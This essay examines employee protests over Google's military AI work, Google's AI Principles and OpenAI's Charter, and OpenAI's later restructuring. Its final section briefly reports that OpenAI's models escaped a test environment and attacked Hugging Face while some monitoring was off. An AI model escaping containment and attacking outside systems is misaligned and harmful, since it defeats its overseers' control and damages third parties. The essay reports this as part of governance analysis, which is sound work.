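Another objection was that Google had given up its influence by leaving. A company with scruples could have stayed and negotiated limits, while its replacement might not bother. Anthropic tried something like this, seeking contract language to bar the use of its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon cut ties with the company in February 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's Claude was still the model used in Maven during the strikes on Iran. Negotiating did not give the supplier much control in this case, though one case can't show that it never works.

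Google faced the same choice two months later. More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and some senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. According to a summary by the news aggregator daily.dev, their main concern was that Google cannot monitor or limit how anyone uses its AI on a classified network with no outside connection. The cloud engineers had declined to build this kind of isolation in 2018. Google, which had already removed the weapons pledge from its AI Principles, signed an agreement to do the classified work.

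The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). A summary of a Guardian report on home.social's *#projectmaven* page says the contract is worth up to $200 million and rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but that Google must adjust its safety settings when the Pentagon asks and has no veto over lawful operations. Google therefore has no means of checking whether the Pentagon keeps to the limits. OpenAI and xAI had signed similar agreements, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's international-affairs site, so a refusal by Google would not have kept AI off the classified networks.

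Employees had one apparent success in 2026, when Google withdrew from a Pentagon drone-swarm programme because of a staff revolt, according to the headline posted to Hacker News. The person who submitted it wrote, "Pushback from employees sometimes WORKS." The overall record suggests that engineers can sometimes keep their own employer out of a project, but that this rarely stops the project.

### Who in the company should decide

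Some people objected less to the employees' views than to their demand for a say. The Straight Dope commenter compared the employees to conscientious objectors and thought the only solution was for them to leave, unless the company was willing to drop its weapons work whenever enough of them signed a petition. A TechSpot reader asked when it had become normal to give "whining children" what they want. In the Hacker News thread on Microsoft, one user doubted that the demands of a handful of employees deserved an article.

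Accountability is a serious concern here. Voters can remove a government that wages a bad war, and shareholders can in principle remove a chief executive. Nobody elected the 4,000 people who signed the letter, and most of Google's staff did not sign it. If the signers had pushed Google into a military contract that most of their colleagues opposed, the same critics might have sympathized more with the colleagues.

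But "leave if you don't like it" assumes that employees know what they are working on, and at Google many did not. In a New York Times article that Slashdot users discussed that October, an engineer who resigned over Maven said that people can believe they are building a tool for one purpose and then discover another. As one Hacker News user explained in 2019, managers can divide a large military system into small, harmless-looking parts, such as software that identifies moving objects, and tell the engineers very little about the whole. An employee can't resign over a contract that the company has hidden from them, so the case for leaving quietly is much stronger at a firm that discloses its military work.

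The critics also treated petitioning and refusing to do the work as the same kind of pressure. People who sign a petition ask management to change a decision, while an engineer who declines to write a piece of software only withholds their own labour, even if the effect is the same because nobody else can easily write it. The engineers who would not build the air gap were withholding their labour. This was inconvenient, but it is hard to see what rule they broke.

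Management made the decision both times, with different results. In 2018 Greene cited the harm to the company, which suggests that the protest worked by making the harm from Maven outweigh its benefits to Google. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the staff's leverage now appeared limited. The share of employees who signed also fell, which supports that judgment. In the spring of 2018, 4,000 signatures represented nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The 2026 letter eventually reached about 1,000 signatures, by UDLAP's count, or about 0.5% of roughly 190,000 employees. Fear may explain part of the fall, since Google dismissed dozens of workers in 2024 after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government.

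People who do resign still get a warm reception on Hacker News. In April 2026 a roboticist who had quit a job over weaponised robots got 110 points for a post about starting a new venture, and a commenter who had also left the defence sector wrote "Good on you". Someone who admires resignation but thinks petitions are presumptuous could applaud that post and still have disliked the Maven letter.

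### What surveys of engineers found

Forum threads overrepresent people with strong opinions. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 100,000 developers in January 2018, two months before the Maven story broke, and included questions about ethics. Nearly 80% of those who answered thought developers have an obligation to consider the ethical implications of their code. But only about a fifth held the developer who wrote unethical code ultimately responsible for it, while more than half chose senior management. Most respondents therefore accepted a weaker version of the staff letter's principle, in which engineers have to consider the consequences of their work but management is mainly responsible for them.

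Those questions did not mention the military. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, asking what they would do if their own organisation took on various projects, including military ones. The results were published in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

| Project | Researchers asked | Would avoid working on it | Would protest publicly |
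|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 306 | 55% | 29% |
| Surveillance | 289 | 29% | 13% |
| Logistics | 281 | 10% | 3% |

Few of these researchers rejected all military work, since only one in ten would have avoided logistics. They objected more as the work came closer to killing, so their view of Maven would probably have depended on whose description they believed. Google described it as a surveillance project, and 29% would have avoided surveillance work, while the academics' letter described it as a step towards autonomous weapons, which 55% would have avoided.

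Evidence from industry points to even less hostility. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) identifies only one contemporary study of how much ethics affects AI firms' willingness to work with the Pentagon. In that study, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2020 that most of the American AI professionals it surveyed felt positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects.

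All these figures describe what people say they think or would do. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computer science students in Canada and the United States, tries to connect beliefs to actual job searches. Students who say they are concerned about military use of their work, and who have applied to Alphabet, Amazon or Microsoft, see a list of those companies' military ties, including Alphabet's cloud services for the American and Israeli armed forces. At Google in 2018, more than 300 employees signed the letter objecting to Maven for every one who resigned over it.

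## Whether corporate AI pledges could be trusted

The Maven protesters had asked Google for a written policy, and Google responded with its AI Principles. OpenAI had published its Charter two months earlier, under no comparable pressure. Both companies were making promises about their own conduct, and it was unclear who could enforce them. The comments in the 2018 Hacker News threads on the two documents are unavailable, so the reactions below come from the press, AI risk forums, and later Hacker News threads about OpenAI.

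### What the two companies promised

In the Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It said its primary fiduciary duty, a duty to put another's interests first, was to humanity. It expected to need a lot of money, but said it would try to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and backers. It expected to publish less of its research over time for safety and security reasons, while sharing more of its safety and policy work.

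The most unusual promise, on long-term safety, was that OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and start helping it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

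OpenAI wanted people to take the Charter seriously. Nine days after its publication, Jack Clark described it to a US House subcommittee as governing the laboratory's work (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018).

Google began with seven objectives. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards and be available for uses that fit these principles. The company then listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

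- technologies likely to cause "overall harm"
- weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people or directly help someone to do so
- surveillance technologies that violate "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google said it would still work with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. Neither company named an outside judge of its compliance or specified a penalty for noncompliance.

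### Who believed them

People who already worried about advanced AI mostly liked the Charter. On LessWrong, a forum whose users had long discussed the subject, one user found it "pretty encouraging" after years of thinking OpenAI's goals dubious or confusing, but didn't know whether the organisation could stick to its principles. Another thought it read as genuine, not as an attempt to appease critics, then wondered whether this was naive. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on getting AI systems to do what people want, was "very excited" and said the stop-and-assist clause suggested that the important developers might cooperate instead of racing.

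The excitement about this clause was reasonable. A company that only wanted good publicity could have made an easier promise than to help a competitor win. Developers in a race may also cut corners because they expect their rivals to, and a promise to drop out gives the leader less reason to hurry, but only if the leader believes it.

OpenAI's expectation that it would publish less was more awkward because of its name. In 2015 Altman had said that its work would be open source and usable by everyone. A LessWrong user pointed out that OpenAI's staff had treated openness as conditional from early on, and quoted one of them as saying, "We are not obligated to share everything". The change was therefore less of a reversal than it looked. However, the programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's official filings year by year, and found that in 2018 it dropped a sentence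 about openly sharing its plans and capabilities.

Another objection was that talk of AGI was premature. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) treated the Charter mainly as an announcement that OpenAI wanted to build machines smarter than people. Someone who thought such machines were decades away could reasonably conclude that the stop-and-assist clause required nothing of OpenAI for now, and OpenAI itself called the timeline uncertain. But companies are most likely to make such a promise while it requires little of them, since a company that is about to win has a strong reason to refuse. The objection is also weaker now, because by April 2026 Altman was writing about whether a handful of companies would control superintelligence.

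Google was criticized more harshly. The Next Web's *Google’s principles for developing AI aren’t good enough* (2018) complained that the company had written its rules only after a military contract got it into trouble, and that the rules had "more wiggle room than a pair of clown pants". The article suggested that Google instead refuse to develop AI for any customer without clear ethical guidelines on its use. That rule would at least have been easier to check than Google's principle that AI should "be socially beneficial".

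BloombergQuint's *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* (2018) found Google explicit about weapons but the rest of the principles full of "lawyerly hedging and vague commitments". It particularly mocked Google's plan to proceed where likely benefits substantially exceeded foreseeable risks, joking that the company had discovered utilitarianism. Kelleher (2018) also called the pledge vague in the headline, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. An article in The Conversation described the principles as a start but called for more concrete commitments on human rights.

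The best defence of a vague public promise is that employees can still use it in an argument with their managers. A general rule also covers products that the company didn't foresee. Google's decision to drop its JEDI bid, partly because of its AI principles, is some evidence for this.

### What the wording left open

The ban on "overall harm" was not really a ban, because Google would go ahead with a project that carried a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google would therefore be judging projects it stood to make money from.

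The weapons exclusion was firmer, but it covered only technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury. Software that analyzes drone footage arguably has sorting as its principal purpose, even if somebody later fires a missile at what it finds. Google's management and staff had disagreed over whether Maven's use of such software directly facilitated injury, so the new rule did not clearly forbid another contract of the same kind.

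Android Police (2018) mocked the phrase "accepted norms" in Google's surveillance exclusion, calling it "whatever doublespeak that means". Governments routinely spy on foreigners, and they differ widely in how much they watch their own citizens. Google named no treaty, court or list of practices that would determine what the norms were.

Google's seventh objective listed four factors for judging a use of its technology: the main purpose and how easily someone could adapt the technology to cause harm, whether it was unique, the scale of the impact, and how closely Google was involved. Maven's software was easy to adapt for targeting and Google was supplying engineers, which counts against the project, but TensorFlow was free for anyone to download, which counts in its favour. Google did not say how to weigh the factors, so a manager could have approved or rejected the project in good faith.

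The Charter did not specify whose values a rival project had to share to count as "value-aligned", and OpenAI would decide whether the project qualified. AI companies tend to think they are more careful than their competitors, so OpenAI could sincerely conclude that the leading project was not safety-conscious enough to deserve help.

The example trigger could also go unmet even if at least one rival would probably build AGI within two years. Suppose that OpenAI has three rivals, each with an independent 30% chance of building AGI in that time. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but no single project has a better-than-even chance, so the trigger isn't met. The clause works best when there is one clear leader. OpenAI would also have to estimate its rivals' chances from outside, when they would probably be keeping their best work secret.

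### Google withdraws its exclusions

Google kept its four exclusions for more than six years, longer than it kept some smaller promises. Its assurance that Duplex would identify itself, for example, had weakened within six months. An April 2024 capture of Google's principles page still shows all four exclusions. Below them is a sentence that was not in the 2018 announcement: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

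On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its list of seven objectives and four exclusions with three broad principles, and explained the change in a post about its annual report on responsible AI. In the post, its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Google (2025) also said it would consider whether a project needed custom research or could rely on widely available technology, which is similar to one of the 2018 factors.

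Google also kept the cost-benefit test. In the current version of its *AI Principles*, the company says it will develop and deploy AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". This is almost the sentence that BloombergQuint ridiculed in 2018, yet Google has dropped the weapons ban that BloombergQuint found explicit. This is probably because an explicit promise can lose a company contracts, while a vague one rarely stops it from doing anything. The critics who wanted clearer commitments were right that these would be more useful, but companies are also more tempted to drop them.

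Google had said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned, and people who think democracies need better military AI may consider the change an improvement. But the change removed a protection shortly before employees needed it. When they asked Pichai in 2026 to refuse classified military work, they no longer had a weapons pledge to cite, and Google signed the agreement.

### OpenAI changes its structure

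Evidence that emerged later strengthened the case of critics who expected profit to override the Charter. According to a timeline that OpenAI published during its dispute with Musk, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and agreed that summer that a for-profit was the next step. OpenAI had an interest in showing that Musk had agreed to this. But by this timeline, its leaders had already been considering a for-profit for months when OpenAI wrote the Charter, which mentions a need to "marshal substantial resources" but not a for-profit.

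OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, capping investors' returns and assigning any profits above the cap to the nonprofit. The Next Web (2020) reported that the journalist Karen Hao spent three days at the company's office and found that its public statements did not match its private conduct.

On paper, though, the change strengthened the Charter by turning a published promise into a term in a contract. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, quotes the new company's operating agreement, under which the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

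In the autumn of 2024, news broke that OpenAI planned to remove the nonprofit's control. The Hacker News thread *OpenAI to become for-profit company* reached 1,346 points, more than five times the Charter's score. One commenter didn't understand why people objected, because since 2019 OpenAI had followed the same model as Mozilla, a nonprofit that owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. This was a fair description of the existing structure, but the plan would end the nonprofit control that OpenAI shared with Mozilla.

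That December, OpenAI formally proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would pursue charity in fields such as health and education. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, objected that OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefited humanity, not to build it. The letter argued that moving control to a for-profit company threatened that mission.

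OpenAI gave up on the full separation in May 2025 but still wanted to remove the cap on profits. It said the cap had made sense when there might be one dominant AGI project, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". In the Hacker News thread *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025), one commenter inferred that OpenAI's leaders no longer expected a single winner. Another replied that the leaders would say this whatever they believed, because it justified removing the cap and made fundraising easier. Both commenters could be right. If OpenAI did expect many strong competitors, its reasoning also weakened the case for the stop-and-assist clause, which suits a race with one leader.

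In a later Hacker News discussion, one commenter held OpenAI to its earlier commitments by quoting the Charter from a copy archived in 2023. The quoted passages covered OpenAI's duty to humanity and its pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The commenter also quoted OpenAI's founding announcement. In May 2025, another commenter thought that, with hindsight, the founders would have started an ordinary company and pledged to give money to charity.

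That would have removed the main obstacle to the restructuring. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". An official had the power to enforce something like the duty to humanity, grandiose as it may have sounded in 2018. This power came from OpenAI's status as a nonprofit with a registered purpose, and no official had a similar power to enforce Google's principles.

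The two attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025 in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the new arrangement with the previous one.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit controls the company | Yes | No | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
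| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Not by default | Yes, with the rest of the Charter |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9 to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the value grows tenfold |

The nonprofit gets its extra shares only if that growth happens within 15 years. Not For Private Gain expressed concern that this deadline would tempt the nonprofit to favour speed when the public needed caution. The Charter had expressed the same concern.

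### Where the Charter stands now

The Charter is still officially in force. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this one of the key concessions. However, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the stop-and-assist commitment isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

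Another gap in the California agreement is that its list of changes requiring notice does not include edits to the Charter, although OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission. The agreement refers to the Charter "as published at" an address on OpenAI's website, which could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever OpenAI later publishes there.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles alongside the old ones. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Euronews (2026) noted that he did not mention stepping aside for another project. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This may suit a field with several leading companies better than the 2018 clause did,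 but it has no trigger and no promise to stop competing. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not say what had become of the clause.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August. The following month, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm that it was still committed to stopping and assisting, and to describe what it had done to prepare. By the end of November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were making a rather different case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Common rules could reduce the danger of a race without requiring anybody to drop out, but competitors would have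 to agree to them. OpenAI could have kept its original promise to stop without their agreement.

The record on the Charter's other promises is mixed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to model releases and met no resistance. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of OpenAI's monitoring had not been running on those tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about earlier warning signs.

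The promise to minimise conflicts of interest looks weaker. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board as of September, and two newly appointed directors ran businesses that were prominent OpenAI customers. The mission's wording matters more under this arrangement, because directors must consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University told Fortune (2026) that neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, which will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

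OpenAI also appears to promise less when it can be penalised for breaking a promise. In its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe to release, it commits to stop development if a model reaches certain critical capabilities. In May 2026 it published a second framework to comply with European rules and California's SB 53, under which it can be penalised for not following its own policy. According to Not For Private Gain, the second framework leaves out the commitment to stop. It also replaces a promise to work with outside evaluators with a statement that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".
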